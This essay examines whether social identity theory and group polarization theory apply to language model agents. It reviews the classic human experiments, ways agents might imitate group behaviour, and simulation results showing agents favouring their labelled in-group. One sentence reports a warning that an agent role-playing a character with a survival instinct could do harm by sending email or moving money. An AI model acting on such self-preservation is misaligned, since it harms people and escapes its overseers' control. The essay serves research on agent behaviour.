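# Do social identity theory and group polarization theory apply to language model agents?

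## What the two theories say about people

Social identity theory and group polarization theory both come from social psychology and explain how belonging to a group changes what people think and do. Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed social identity theory at the University of Bristol in the 1970s. It concerns favouritism, which means giving more points, trust or credence to one's own group (the in-group) than to another group (an out-group). Group polarization theory holds that people who already lean the same way on a question tend to lean further that way after discussing it. Psychologists have proposed several competing causes for this shift.

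Language model agents now do some things that look like this. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, simulated small societies of agents that could compliment, criticise or cooperate, and found that they treated their own arbitrarily named group better once the group names were visible. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that models adopted a wrong answer more often when a majority of their own group gave it. Other researchers have had agents discuss a question and looked for the same hardening of opinion that discussion produces in people. Similar behaviour doesn't yet mean that either theory applies, because each theory is a claim about causes, and different causes can produce the same behaviour.

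A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In pretraining, the first stage of making one, developers adjust the model until it predicts well across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Instruction tuning is further training, on examples of requests and suitable replies, that makes the model follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop with a prompt, a record of past events and the ability to send messages or take actions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a specification, and notes that one model can behave quite differently under different specifications. A persona, a common part of the specification, is a description in the prompt of the person the model is to play.

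### Social identity theory

When Tajfel and Turner began, a prominent explanation of hostility between groups was realistic conflict theory. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues had assigned boys at holiday camps to rival groups, arranged contests that only one side could win, and watched friendships across the new boundary dissolve. On this view groups turn against each other because they want things that they cannot both have. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted this as far as it went. But favouritism also appeared where the groups had nothing to fight over, and to account for that they proposed a chain of causes, which comes down to five steps:

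1. Categorization: people sort others, and themselves, into social categories. Once a category is prominent, its members look more alike to them than before, and members of different categories look more different.
2. Identification: people take the category into their picture of themselves. Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from the categories the person feels he or she belongs to.
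3. Comparison: people judge how good their group is by setting it beside another group, on some attribute that both sides value.
4. A motive for positive distinctiveness: people want to think well of themselves, and since part of the self now hangs on the group, they want the comparison to come out in the group's favour.
5. Favouritism: people rate the in-group higher or give it more, because that makes the comparison come out as they want.

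The theory predicts that people will favour their own group only under three conditions. Members must have internalized their membership, not just been labelled by others. The situation must offer an attribute worth comparing, and members must see the out-group as a relevant rival. Turner tested the second condition with 144 male undergraduates in groups of three. They discussed an issue in what they believed was an assessment of verbal intelligence, then rated the groups' work. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence important for people like them, favoured their own group's work more than science students did.

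Belonging to a group does not always lead people to favour it. Members of a low-status group may leave it, compare themselves with somebody worse off, or decide that the attribute on which they compare badly doesn't matter. If they regard the ranking as legitimate, they may accept it, and Tajfel and Turner cite studies in which members of subordinate minorities rated the dominant group above their own. Hornsey (2008), in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, therefore describes Tajfel's theory as at heart a theory of social change, concerned with when people put up with a hierarchy and when they try to overturn it. The laboratory experiment that made the theory famous does not include a status hierarchy or these responses to one.

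### The minimal group experiment

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) wanted to create groups whose members had no shared history, old hostility or personal gain that would give them a reason to favour their own group. In one version, participants estimated the number of dots on a page, and the experimenters then told them that they were "overestimators" or "underestimators", regardless of their actual estimates. Participants knew only the name of their group, not who else was in it, and never dealt with its other members.

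They then filled in booklets of allocation matrices. Each matrix had two rows of numbers, one for each of two recipients, whom the participant knew only by code number and group. Choosing a column gave the upper number of points to one recipient and the lower to the other. Participants never allocated points to themselves. The centre of the matrix offered an equal split, which was 13 or 17 points each according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The columns towards the ends suited aims other than equality.

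In an example matrix, the in-group member's row runs from 7 to 19 in steps of one, and the out-group member's row runs from 1 to 25 in steps of two. The last column (19 and 25) gives the in-group member the most he can get and has the largest total, but it leaves the out-group member ahead. The first column (7 and 1) puts the in-group member ahead by six points but gives him twelve fewer points than the last column does. Someone who merely wants his side to do well should choose the last column, so only someone who cares about being ahead has a reason to choose the first.

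Participants favoured their own group, but fairness also had considerable influence on their choices, which retellings of the experiment often omit. Tajfel and Turner report that when participants had to choose between a larger payment for their own group and a larger lead over the other group, the lead mattered more. The theory rests heavily on this result. A wish to come out ahead of the other group explains why someone would reduce their own group's payment in order to reduce the other group's even more, whereas generosity towards their own group would only explain a preference for the largest payment to it.

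Later versions of the experiment ruled out some alternative explanations. People labelled as overestimators might favour one another because they assume they are alike, so Michael Billig and Tajfel assigned participants to groups by coin toss and told them so. Participants still favoured their own group. Turner had participants divide money or points between themselves and an anonymous other person, so anything they gave away reduced their own share. They kept relatively less when the other person belonged to the in-group than when that person belonged to the out-group, even though the groups had meant nothing to them before the experiment.

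Tajfel and Turner argued against the explanation that participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted. Someone who is sorted into group X and then asked to pay members of X and Y may well conclude that they are supposed to treat the two groups differently. But in interviews after the sessions, only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it. Hornsey considers the matter settled, partly because people behave much the same even when experimenters tell them the hypothesis.

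Tajfel also replied that even if a mere hint does set off competition, one still has to explain why it does so this easily, rather than prompting an even split or a joint effort to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. This is a fair question, but social identity is not the only possible answer. Participants may have learned that groups compete, and may follow that norm without their self-image being involved. Tajfel and colleagues themselves first explained their results by a norm of competitive group behaviour. Social identity theory came later, when that explanation seemed not to explain where the norm came from.

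### Reciprocity and self-esteem

The most serious rival explanation is that participants base their choices on what they expect to receive from others. Each person's payment depends on what the other participants write in their booklets. Participants may therefore favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return, and short-change the out-group because they expect it to do the same to them. Jacob Rabbie and his colleagues argued along these lines, and in 1989 they showed that participants favour the *out-group* when they believe that its members control their payment.

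In the more direct test, in 1993, Toshio Yamagishi, Karp, Jin and Shinotsuka told participants that their own outcomes did not depend on anyone else's allocations. The favouritism disappeared, even though the groups and their labels stayed the same. However, Diehl found in 1990 that people still favoured their own group after hearing that the out-group was treating them fairly. That counts against the idea that people favour their own group because they expect unfair treatment from the other one. It doesn't rule out the other half of the reciprocity account, because participants could still have expected favours from their own group.

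According to Hornsey, many theorists now treat interdependence as part of the identity process. In their view, people notice that their fates are linked and use this as one cue to who belongs together. This may be true, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle, because an experiment in which favouritism disappears when people stop expecting a reward then counts against neither side. Critics have complained more generally that the social identity approach has become broad enough to explain almost any result.

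The evidence for the self-esteem motive is no stronger. In 1990, Michael Hogg and Dominic Abrams drew two predictions from the theory, that people with low self-esteem should show more favouritism and that showing favouritism should raise self-esteem. Rubin and Hewstone's 1998 meta-analysis found more support for the second prediction than for the first. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that the need for self-esteem causes favouritism. Defenders reply that researchers mostly measured how people felt about themselves as individuals, while the theory concerns how they feel about themselves as group members. Turner denied that the theory had ever implied such a simple link between self-esteem and favouritism. Hornsey reports that many of the theory's original developers have since stopped discussing self-esteem, and that researchers now pay more attention to other motives, such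 as the wish for a distinct identity or for less uncertainty about how to think and act.

Social identity theory explains why people favour their in-group better than it explains why they attack an out-group, a criticism Hornsey traces to Marilynn Brewer's 1979 work. Someone who gives his own side 14 points and the other side 12 has shown favouritism, but may bear the other side no ill will.

### Self-categorization theory

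After Tajfel's death in 1982, Turner and his colleagues developed the first two steps of the chain into self-categorization theory, which they published in 1987 in *Rediscovering the Social Group*. Self-categorization means seeing oneself as an interchangeable member of a group and taking on what is typical of it. People can categorize themselves at several levels: as human beings, as members of a group, or as distinct individuals. As one level becomes more prominent, the others become less so.

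Which category people use to think of themselves at a given moment depends on accessibility and fit. A category is accessible when the situation has just brought it to mind or when the person uses it habitually. It fits when it matches the differences the person sees. Turner's group expressed part of fit as the meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference between members of different categories divided by the average difference among members of the same category. If engineers and lawyers at a meeting disagree with each other and agree among themselves, the ratio is high and people will start to think of themselves as engineers and lawyers. They won't if the disagreements cut across the professions. The categories also fit better if the engineers say the kind of thing people expect of engineers.

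Once people think of themselves as members of a group, they see themselves and other members through the group's prototype, a mental picture of what defines the group in that setting. Turner called this depersonalization. Members also look to the prototype for what they ought to think and do, so they conform without anyone pressing them. They expect to agree with one another, and when they don't, they suspect that they may be wrong. They don't expect to agree with an out-group. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, as reported by Soffer and colleagues, people went along with an obviously incorrect answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when their own group gave the answer, and 8% when an out-group gave it.

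Self-categorization theory did not include an explicit motive. It assumes that people see themselves as group members, but not that they want the group to look good. The problems concerning self-esteem therefore largely don't affect it. Much of the dispute about payments doesn't either, because the theory's main predictions are about agreement and conformity, not money. When experimenters make a group more prominent, people describe themselves in more stereotypical terms and see their group as more uniform, which supports the theory. The main criticism has been that the theory is too rigid, because people can hold several identities at once, and real groups often tolerate dissent and sometimes welcome it.

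### Group polarization

In group polarization, discussion moves a group further in the direction it was already leaning. In 1961 James Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a risky but more attractive one, and found that they recommended more risk after discussing the case in a group. Psychologists at first called this the risky shift. In 1969 Moscovici and Zavalloni found a similar effect on political attitudes. Discussion strengthened French students' favourable view of de Gaulle and their unfavourable view of Americans. In 1972 Myers and Arenson showed that the direction of the shift depends on how the group was leaning at the start, and is not always towards risk.

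Group polarization means that after a discussion, a group's average opinion moves further in the direction it already leaned. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) counted more than 200 studies that had found this effect, both in and outside laboratories, and stated that it requires members to share the same initial inclination.

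The word "polarization" also commonly describes two camps moving apart, which is called divergence here. The article *Knowledge through social networks* notes that the two uses will often be at odds, because a single group can only move to one extreme if its members stay more or less together. Group polarization can produce divergence when the camps talk separately. Myers and Bishop showed this in 1970 with people of high and low racial prejudice. Each group discussed the subject separately, and the gap between the groups widened. A later experiment showed that discussion can have the opposite effect when the two camps talk together.

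A shift in the average can also result from conformity alone (changing one's answer to match what others have been seen to say). If four people stand at 7 on a nine-point scale and one stands at 3, their average is 6.2. When the one joins the majority, the average rises to 7. The group has polarized by the definition, yet nobody holds a more extreme opinion than the majority held at the start. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude suspected that much of the literature reported shifts of this kind, since the shifts they reviewed occurred mainly in groups with a majority on one side and a minority on the other. They also cited a study in which individuals did become more extreme, so conformity by minorities does not explain the whole effect. Distinguishing the two requires each member's starting and final positions, not just the group average.

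### Why discussion makes opinions more extreme

According to the persuasive-arguments account, people polarize because they learn new arguments from each other. Every question has a pool of arguments for and against, and each person knows only some of them. People mostly voice arguments for the side they favour. So if four members of a group each know two different arguments for a proposal, and all four know the same argument against it, discussion can leave everybody with eight arguments for and one against. We would expect them to become more confident in the proposal. The account also implies that discussion should change little when everyone already knows the same arguments.

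Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, the main proponents of persuasive arguments theory, showed that people's opinions shift when they hear new arguments, even if they don't learn what position anyone holds. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization*, varied the number and persuasiveness of the arguments and found that both mattered. This supported the general idea but was evidence against a version in which people take a weighted average of the arguments they have heard, because hearing more arguments of the same strength moved people's opinions but would not move an average.

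According to the social-comparison account, many people want to look good beside others by being a little better than average in whatever direction their group admires. Before the discussion, they underestimate how far others share their view, so they hold back. When they learn where the others stand, they find that they stand out less than they had supposed, and they move further in the admired direction. If all of them do this, the group's average moves the same way. On this account, people respond to others' positions rather than their reasons, and in several experiments people shifted after seeing only the distribution of answers, without any discussion.

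Such experiments don't quite refute the persuasive-arguments account, even though participants hear no arguments, because a person who sees that everyone else chose 8 can wonder why and think of reasons. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice* reports supporting evidence from two experiments with 122 female undergraduates, who appeared to admire extreme choices because such a choice suggests that whoever made it has good reasons.

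Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that both processes were at work, with comparison giving people the motive to shift and arguments making the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied the same year, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for the shift.

A sharper test is to form a group from two halves with opposing views. If members compare themselves mainly with those on their own side, each half should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow. If members respond to arguments, each half should hear new reasons from the other and the gap should shrink. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments, with 455 undergraduates. The gap shrank greatly, although there was also a small polarization effect. It shrank less on popular topics,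 as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments. This is good evidence that arguments cause much of the change in attitudes. It does not rule out an effect of comparison, because the prediction that the gap will grow assumes that people ignore the opposing half.

Self-categorization theorists argue that groups polarize because members conform to the group's prototype, its most typical position, which need not be the average. The most typical member is the one with the highest ratio of distance from the out-group to average distance from the other members. Suppose four members stand at 6, 7, 8 and 9 on the nine-point scale, and the out-group they have in mind stands at 3. Their ratios are 1.5, 3, 3.75 and 3 respectively. The prototype is therefore 8, while the average is 7.5, so a group that conforms to its prototype will become more extreme. On this account polarization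 depends on which out-group people have in mind, and a group that defines itself against extremists should move towards the middle. Self-categorization theorists also reject the distinction between learning from others and wanting to please them, because they think members treat their own group's view as evidence about what is right.

Researchers have not settled on one cause of group polarization. Brauer and colleagues, citing reviews that include Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, judged that persuasive arguments and social comparison both had abundant support as explanations. In his 1984 dissertation, *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, Hale proposed that both operate and that comparison matters more as a question becomes more ambiguous. A much later article on method, *Meta-analysis*, still uses as its example of an unanswered question whether the cause is pressure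 to fit the group's norm or a change in what people know.

Brauer and colleagues added a cause that none of the three accounts includes. Repeatedly stating an opinion might make it more extreme, whatever the others in the discussion do. Ordinary discussions cannot isolate this effect, because speaking and listening go together. So they put 140 students into 35 groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, and had them meet in pairs for one-minute exchanges. A fixed schedule determined who spoke about what, so that the number of times a student stated a view on an issue (from none to six) was almost unrelated to the number of times the student heard about it from others. Students' opinions became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments, and a second study confirmed this by instructing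 some groups to reuse each other's arguments and others to avoid it.

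## What it would mean for the theories to apply to language models

Suppose an agent on the Blue team divides ten points between another Blue agent and a Gold agent, giving eight to the Blue one. Saying that social identity theory applies to this agent could mean any of three things. The predictive claim is that the theory correctly predicts what agents do. The causal claim adds that some process in the agent plays the role that the theory gives to identification and comparison in people. The psychological claim adds that the agent has the motives and self-image that the theory assumes. It would have to think of itself as Blue and want Blue to do better than Gold because its opinion of itself depends on that.

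### What each claim adds

The eight points support the predictive claim only weakly, because almost any theory of groups would predict that Blue gets more. The total is also fixed, so every extra point for Blue is one fewer for Gold. The split therefore cannot distinguish between aiming to get Blue a lot of points and aiming to put Blue ahead of Gold. Tajfel's matrices did distinguish between these aims, so a better test would give agents the same matrices. It would also check whether favouritism fades where the theory predicts, for example when the groups have no basis for comparison.

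Even if a theory predicts the behaviour of language model agents well, it may not correctly explain what causes that behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. This can work whether or not the thing has any. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulations built on language models, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who mistake plausible behaviour for evidence of a faithful mechanism may build simulations that fail when conditions change.

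Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that if an agent's choices are consistent enough, a researcher can give every option a number such that the agent reliably picks the higher one, but this doesn't show that the agent computes those numbers and uses them to choose. Similarly, "this agent favours Blue" may summarize a hundred choices without identifying what caused them.

If the causal claim is true of the Blue agent, the agent has an internal state that represents its membership in the Blue team. This state feeds into a comparison of the two teams, and the result moves the split from 5–5 to 8–2. If researchers removed that state and changed nothing else, the split should return to 5–5. The state should also affect other behaviour, such as how much the agent trusts what other Blue agents tell it.

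It is hard to say how closely such a process must match the human one. If any process that leads from a label to favouritism counts, then a line of code that adds three points for a matching label would have a social identity. If the process must include a need for self-esteem, perhaps only people qualify. Williams faces the same problem in assessing claims that language models have "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning states that do what pleasure and pain do, whether or not the model feels anything. The paper distinguishes thin criteria, such as an internal state that responds systematically to the right situations, from thicker criteria about what the state then does. The three studies it examines meet the thin criteria but leave the thicker ones largely untested. A reasonable standard for social identity would require a state that responds to group membership and to how the groups compare,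 and that changes several kinds of behaviour.

Some of the theories require much less of an agent than others. The persuasive-arguments account requires only that an agent change its answer when it receives a new reason. Self-categorization theory requires the agent to represent itself as a group member and to represent what is typical of the group, but it includes no explicit motive. Social identity theory and the social-comparison account both require something like a wish to compare well. Agents could therefore polarize by exchanging arguments, as people can, even if nothing in them resembles an identity.

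The psychological claim also requires that Blue's lead matter to the agent as its own. Williams calls the corresponding feature of pleasure and pain "mineness", and doubts that current evidence shows it. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found patterns of internal activity in one of the company's models that correspond to emotions, but the model used the same patterns for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. If a model handles group membership this way, it may represent "this speaker is a loyal Blue" identically for itself and for anyone else. It could have this knowledge about group members without being one itself. But the standard should be no stricter for agents than for people, and the evidence that self-esteem drives favouritism is weak in people too.

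### Four kinds of imitation

On the analogue account, something in the agents plays the causal role that the theory gives to identity, comparison or argument in people. On the imitation account, agents reproduce how people write or behave in such situations, without that causal process. But "imitation" covers at least four ways an agent could arrive at eight points for Blue.

The model may recall the result of a known experiment. For example, it may recognize a minimal group experiment from its training data and give the answer that the participants gave. Removing identifying details from the prompt may not prevent this. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can infer a scenario from the details that remain. Researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour of simulated societies comes from such recall. If recall is the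 whole explanation, group labels should have little effect in a setting that doesn't resemble any published study.

A model can also imitate a human group member without drawing on knowledge of any experiment. Novels, sports reports and online quarrels often show people favouring their own side, so in a plausible continuation of a story about a Blue player, the player favours Blue. If the model is imitating a character, the split of points should change with the character, and a Blue player described in the prompt as scrupulously fair should give five points to each side.

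Another possibility is that the agent is following a hint in the prompt. If the prompt gives only the agent's team and the teams of the two recipients, team membership is the only basis for choosing between them. A model trained to follow instructions may act as if it had been told to use it. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) shows how easily researchers can add such hints unintentionally, using an imagined simulation in which 100 agents talk about a new technology and decide whether to adopt it. Left alone, the agents might chat about the weather, so the researcher tells them to concentrate on the product, limits the length of their conversations and reminds them to use what they have heard. Each step is sensible, but together they move the researcher from "modelling decisions" towards "staging decisions".

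Finally, the agent may copy behaviour it can see in its context, the text the model is given before it produces its next output. If the record of past rounds shows Blue agents repeatedly giving eight points to other Blue agents, the agent may continue the pattern by giving eight as well. The model doesn't need to have learned anything about groups to do this, and could just as easily continue a record of people choosing tea over coffee. If the agent is only copying, it should show no favouritism in the first round, when there is nothing to copy.

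More than one of these can operate in the same experiment, so ruling out recall doesn't rule out imitation. For instance, a label might work as a hint in the first round, and the record of that round might then give every agent a pattern to copy.

### Language models as role-players

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue for seeing what language models do as role-play. A chatbot's conversation begins with text, hidden from the user, that describes the chatbot's character and usually includes sample dialogue. The model continues this text in the way its training data make most plausible, so it produces what such a character would say. The character changes with the conversation. If the conversation resembles a love triangle, a familiar plot, the model may begin to play the rejected lover. By the same reasoning, an agent told that it is on the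 Blue team and that Gold is a rival may begin to play the loyal teammate.

Unlike an actor, who knows the part in advance, a model settles its part as it goes. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model that has agreed to think of an object just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without ever choosing an object. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. A Blue agent's loyalty may be settled the same way. If so, repeated runs of the same prompt should produce some loyal agents and some indifferent ones, and each should stay in character once its first messages are in the record. On this view, everything the model says is role-play, and the underlying model has no beliefs or goals of its own.

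Their argument concerns base models, which have only been pretrained, and they say it is unclear how far it holds after further training. This is a serious limit here, because experiments on groups of agents generally use instruction-tuned models. They also warn that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who has the instinct, if the agent can send email or move money.

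Williams, following Dung and Thormann (2026), distinguishes two versions of the role-play view. In situational role-play, a model plays a character only when something in the prompt calls for one. On the persona-selection view, even the ordinary assistant is a character, which the model learned to represent in pretraining and which later training refined. If the persona-selection view is right, the model's correct answers about arithmetic are role-play too. Calling an agent's favouritism role-play would then be true, but it wouldn't distinguish the favouritism from anything else the model does. The imitation account therefore needs the situational version, on which only some of the model's behaviour is role-play.

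Critics of the role-play view think that mental states, or something close to them, help explain what these systems do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on many philosophical accounts, agents with a written memory have beliefs and desires, because the sentences in their memory have meanings and directly cause their behaviour. If the Blue agent's memory contains the sentence "Gold cheated us in round 3", and the agent gives Gold less as a result, the sentence functions much like a belief. The paper concedes that philosophers who define mental states by the detailed workings of human minds may disagree.

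In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and ties each one to the memory of a particular conversation instead of to the model. In simulated groups, one model often runs both teams, and it can hardly be loyal to both at once. On Chalmers's view, though, two quasi-agents with separate memories could each be loyal to their own team.

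Other critics accept that models produce characters but deny that the characters' mental states must be pretended. Williams reports that Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin hold that any such states would belong to the persona, which the model brings about rather than acts out. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge from the exchange between model and user, and compares this to people playing Dungeons & Dragons together. Williams leans cautiously towards the role-play view, because a model's persona seems to depend on a small, explicit internal representation of a character. That looks more like a person keeping a part in mind than like a human personality.

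Experiments can address part of this dispute. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, then examined whether the models represented the figures' outdated beliefs as true. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, training a large model on 300 answers in character raised the outdated beliefs' scores by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method of training a character raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time. The probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text, but the results still suggest that role-play varies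 in how deeply it affects a model.

The same method could test an agent that repeats its team's wrong answer. The agent may still represent the answer as false, or it may have come to represent it as true. Self-categorization theory predicts that the representation will change, because it holds that members treat their own group's view as evidence.

### Whether a learned process can be a real one

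Asking whether a behaviour is imitation or the result of a working process confuses where the behaviour came from with how it works now. A model that learned about teams from human writing may have stored many examples of what team members do. It may also have learned a more general process, such as keeping track of who is on which side and how each side has treated the other. That process would help it predict new stories about teams, so training could well favour it. The model would have learned the process through imitation, but the process would still cause the agent's choices.

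*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives some evidence that this kind of learning is possible. The researchers trained ten models from three families on immediate reactions that stem from a single core belief. The models' choices then shifted towards that belief at every other level of cognition measured, as a theory of human cognition had predicted. In roles that the training hadn't used, the shift was 44–88% of its original size, so what the models learned depended partly on the role. Because the training text was synthetic and built around one belief at a time, the results leave open whether ordinary human writing has taught models a process like social identification.

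People also learn how groups behave by imitation. A child who arrives at a school with two rival houses learns from the other children whether the rivalry is serious, and then behaves as they do. If Tajfel's participants were following a norm of competition, they must have learned it somewhere too. Following one's group is the central process in self-categorization theory. So an agent copying its team is not in itself evidence against the theories. If the agent copies Blue because it is on the Blue team, it is doing what self-categorization theory describes, but if it is only continuing the most common pattern in its record, it will copy Gold just as readily.

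Recall and obedience are clearer alternatives to the analogue account than role-play is. An agent can report what participants did in 1971, or carry out what it takes to be an instruction, without any process concerned with its own group. But playing a loyal teammate well in a new situation may require the agent to work out what a loyal teammate would do.

The best argument that language models could have a real analogue of social identity is that these theories identify causes by their effects. Suppose an agent's group membership affects its allocations, trust and opinions together, carries over to strangers and new settings, and stops having these effects when researchers suppress one internal state. That state would then function as an identity. Denying this because the model learned from text, or because it isn't a person, would add a condition that the theories don't contain. The extra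 condition would also be of little use in predicting what a large population of agents will do.

The strongest objection to applying the theories to agents is that an agent has nothing to gain. Participants in the original experiments were dividing real money, and according to social identity theory their self-image was also at stake. An agent has no use for the points in a prompt, and researchers can switch its loyalty from the Blue team to the Gold team by editing a word. The ease of the switch is a weak objection, since people also favour groups they were assigned to by a coin toss. The lack of stakes is a more serious one, but it counts mainly against the psychological claim. Asking agents why they favoured their team won't settle that claim, because a model that has learned how people favour their group has also learned how they justify it. Wu and colleagues likewise object to simulations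 that rely on models' explanations of their own decisions.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) describes several experiments that each change one thing. In the first, agents divide ten points between an in-group and an out-group member, with or without the option of keeping some for themselves. With that option, giving points to others leaves the agent with fewer. In the second, the researcher writes the record of earlier rounds and can make it show the agent's own group favouring the other side. The third gives familiar partners new names, and the fourth introduces strangers who have a team label but no history.

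A record in which Blue favours Gold is especially useful because two related theories predict different responses to it. In social identity theory, members want their group to come out ahead, so a Blue agent should resist this norm. In self-categorization theory, members do what is typical of their group, so the agent should follow it. An agent that simply copies would also follow it, so the record must show Gold behaving differently for researchers to see which group the agent copies. Researchers also need to state beforehand that the groups compete over points. Otherwise a supporter of social identity theory could reply that Blue was competing to be the more generous team.

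To study group polarization, researchers can give agents arguments without revealing anyone's conclusions, or conclusions without the arguments. They also need to know the model's default opinion, the answer it tends to give when asked alone without a persona, because a group that merely drifts back to that answer can look as if it is polarizing.

Researchers can test causes most directly by intervening on a model's internal activity, provided they both add and remove the state they are studying. Williams describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern that tracked a model's preferences between tasks. Adding the pattern changed what the model chose, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the pattern could influence choices without being necessary for the ones the model normally made. An internal marker of group membership would need to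 affect the model's behavior both when added and when removed.

Where a prediction depends on which theory or which version of imitation is at work, the table names it.

| Test | Analogue account | Imitation account |
|---|---|---|
| Costly choices: the agent may keep points for itself | The agent still gives the in-group member more than the out-group member, as people did in Turner's experiment. | Recall: favouritism shrinks, unless the model recalls Turner's experiment. Obedience: it shrinks, because the label is no longer the only thing to act on. Role-play: it depends on the character. Copying: it matches the record. |
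| A history in which the in-group favours outsiders | Social identity theory: the agent resists and gives outsiders less than its group does. Self-categorization theory: it follows its own group, even if the other group behaves differently. | Copying: the agent follows the most common pattern, whichever group set it. Recall: it favours its own group regardless. |
| Renamed partners, with team labels still visible | Favouritism stays the same and extends to strangers with the same label. | Copying: favouritism disappears if the agent was responding to particular partners, and remains if it was continuing a pattern between teams. Recall, role-play and obedience: no change. |
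| Arguments without positions | Persuasive arguments: opinions shift, and new arguments matter more than repeated ones. Social comparison: little shift. | Copying: the agent moves towards the side that fills more of the text, and repetition works as well as novelty. |
| Positions without arguments | Social comparison: the agent moves beyond the group's average in the direction the group admires. Persuasive arguments: little shift, unless the agent thinks of reasons itself. | Copying: the agent moves to the average or the majority and stops there. Role-play: it may go further, as people do. |
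| Unfamiliar group settings | Favouritism appears wherever the theory's conditions hold and fades where they don't. | Recall: it disappears. Role-play: it appears where a person in the story would show it. Obedience: it appears whenever the prompt draws attention to groups. |
| Changed training data | Removing accounts of the experiments makes little difference. Changing how ordinary text portrays groups may alter the process, if the model learned it there. | Recall: removing accounts of the experiments ends the effect. Role-play: reversing how stories portray group loyalty reverses it. Copying: neither change matters much. |
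| Interventions on internal representations | Suppressing the agent's representation of its own membership reduces favouritism in points, trust and judgement together. Strengthening it has the opposite effect. | Recall: suppressing the representation of the known experiment is enough. Role-play: changing the representation of the character is enough, and the same representation serves for any character. |

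## What group labels do to agents' choices and judgements

Social identity theory begins with categorization, the step researchers can most easily recreate with agents because they only need to add a group name to the prompt. Identification, comparison and the wish for one's group to be distinct are harder to observe. Many experiments therefore vary the group name and measure the agents' behavior without testing the steps in between.

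### Favouritism in a simulated society

Each of Lee's simulations contained 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon, invented names with no associations. Each agent's prompt contained a short personality description, a summary of its past interactions and a trust score for each of the other 19 agents. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. On each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip about a third agent or criticize the partner.

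The program then updated the trust scores by fixed rules. A compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, cooperation raised it by 0.20, criticism lowered it by 0.15, and a neutral response left it unchanged. The models therefore affected the scores only through the actions they chose. Each agent acted about 25 times, so it approached any given partner only once or twice. Its history with particular partners can therefore explain little of what it did.

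Lee compared three conditions. The prompts hid the partner's group in the first and showed it in the other two. In the third, they also limited each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its own turns. Lee ran 20 simulations per condition with each of six instruction-tuned models, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters and were far smaller than the leading commercial models.

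Trust bias is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. Action homophily applies the same subtraction to the change in trust from each interaction, so it reflects how agents acted before the effects built up. To compute network assortativity, Lee linked every pair of agents whose average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then measured how much the links tended to connect agents in the same group.

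| Model | Trust bias, labels hidden | Trust bias, labels visible | Trust bias, labels visible and cooperation limited | Action homophily, labels visible | Assortativity, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.022 | −0.012 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.021 |
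| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.018 | −0.006 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.011 | −0.042 |

All six models favoured their own group once they could see the labels, mostly by being friendly to their own side and neutral to the other. Llama, for example, complimented in-group partners 11.9 percentage points more often than out-group partners. Since a compliment is worth 0.15 of trust, that comes to about 0.018 per interaction, nearly all of Llama's measured homophily. No model criticized or gossiped more when the labels were visible. Favouritism without hostility is the kind of behaviour that social identity theory explains best. Counting each type of action would not reveal this favouritism, because the difference lies in who received the compliments.

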